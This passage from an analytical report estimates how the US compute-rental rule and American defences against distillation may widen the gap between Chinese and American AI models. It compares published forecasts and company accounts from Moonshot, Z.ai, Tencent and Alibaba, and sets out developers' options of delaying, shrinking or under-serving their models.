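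13 × ln(1.5) ÷ ln(16) ≈ 1.9 months

Losing a fifth would add only one month. These numbers are much lower than the compute delays because they measure how long American developers took to make the same progress, and American developers progress quickly by using more compute and better methods at once. The calculation also assumes that Chinese methods keep improving at the usual rate. If lost experiments slowed that improvement, the gap would grow further over the following years.

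Distillation seems to affect the gap more than the loss of rented compute does. The Institute for Progress estimates that training on the output of American models recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, which leaves a gap close to the seven months Epoch AI has measured. ChinaTalk describes the evidence for this estimate as useful but scarce. The Institute campaigns for tighter limits on cloud access, but the estimate does not obviously favour its case because it makes distillation look like the greater threat to the American lead.

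Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences against distillation around the time of the new rule. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences held and developers found no other source of data, the gap could widen by several months even if Chinese companies kept all their rented chips. A wider gap in 2027 would therefore not by itself show that the rental rule had worked.

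Even where distillation continues, it does little to replace lost pretraining compute. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, finds that distillation is widespread in industry but is used mainly to give selected skills to smaller models that are cheaper to run.

### Forecasts and developers' own accounts

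Published forecasts of the slowdown are hard to compare because they measure different things, and several combine the effects of the rental rule and the defences against distillation.

| Source | What is late | Estimated effect | Role of distillation defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | Compute in large clusters | A bit more than a month by the end of 2028 for every 10 points of rented compute stopped | Not included |
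| Person familiar with Moonshot | Major releases | Interval grows from 6 months to 12 or more if all overseas access ends | Also slowed development |
| Person familiar with Z.ai | GLM-5.5 | From late 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later | Partly responsible |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese models compared with Western ones | Gap grows from three to six months to about nine | Main condition for the estimate |

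Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, its next flagship model, K4, would arrive in January 2027, but the person familiar with the company expects it around the middle of 2027. If the interval between releases depended only on available chip time, doubling it from six months to twelve would mean Moonshot had lost half of its usable compute. That is believable for a company that prefers to rent abroad, but it is a poor guide to the effect on DeepSeek or ByteDance. The mid-2027 estimate also assumes Moonshot loses all overseas access, which may not happen if BIS grants some licences or Moonshot finds chips elsewhere.

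Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, when existing rentals could still continue, so the rule does not explain why the company had already fallen behind. One of Reuters' sources attributed part of the delay to distillation defences. The rule could add to the delay in 2027.

Executives at the larger companies are less specific. Tencent's Martin Lau, who warned of later training timelines, also expects Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run and thinks the domestic chip industry is progressing very fast, Hürriyet Daily News reports. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head.

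Executives have an incentive to blame Washington for a late model, but they also have reasons not to worry investors by warning of slower progress. Their statements are good evidence that compute is scarce, but much weaker evidence of how many months of delay the rule will cause, since neither Lau nor Wu gave a number.

Kyle Chan told Lin that he expects the gap with leading American models to widen in the near term, and that developers who have already adapted to Chinese hardware will have a head start. He thinks the shift could make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

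### A late run, a weaker model or a slower service

A developer that loses compute can respond in three ways, and each has different consequences for the frontier.

A developer can wait, as DeepSeek did after its failed run on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). A delayed run can still produce as good a model as the developer planned, but competitors will have advanced by the time it is ready. The formula at the start of this section describes this response best.

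A developer that loses compute can keep its release date by training a smaller model. By the square-root rule for model size, a developer that lost a third of its training compute would choose a model with about 18 per cent fewer parameters. Z.ai's recent releases seem to reflect this choice. While GLM-5.5, designed with roughly 3 trillion parameters, was late, the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If the company's own claim is right, better methods can make up for a good deal of missing size.

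A restricted developer can also train the planned model on time but serve fewer users. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that in 2025 Moonshot admitted its newly released Kimi K2 was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly postponed a launch to avoid similar trouble. Publishing the weights helps, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips. A test of the model's abilities would show no effect from the restriction, even though many people could not use the model when they wanted to.

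Poor service can still delay later training runs by reducing income. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are not profitable and have to keep releasing models to raise money. Morningstar analyst Ivan Su calls stalling "an existential risk" for such companies. A company that turns away customers to protect one training run may therefore struggle to pay for the next, and its engineers may leave for employers with more chips.
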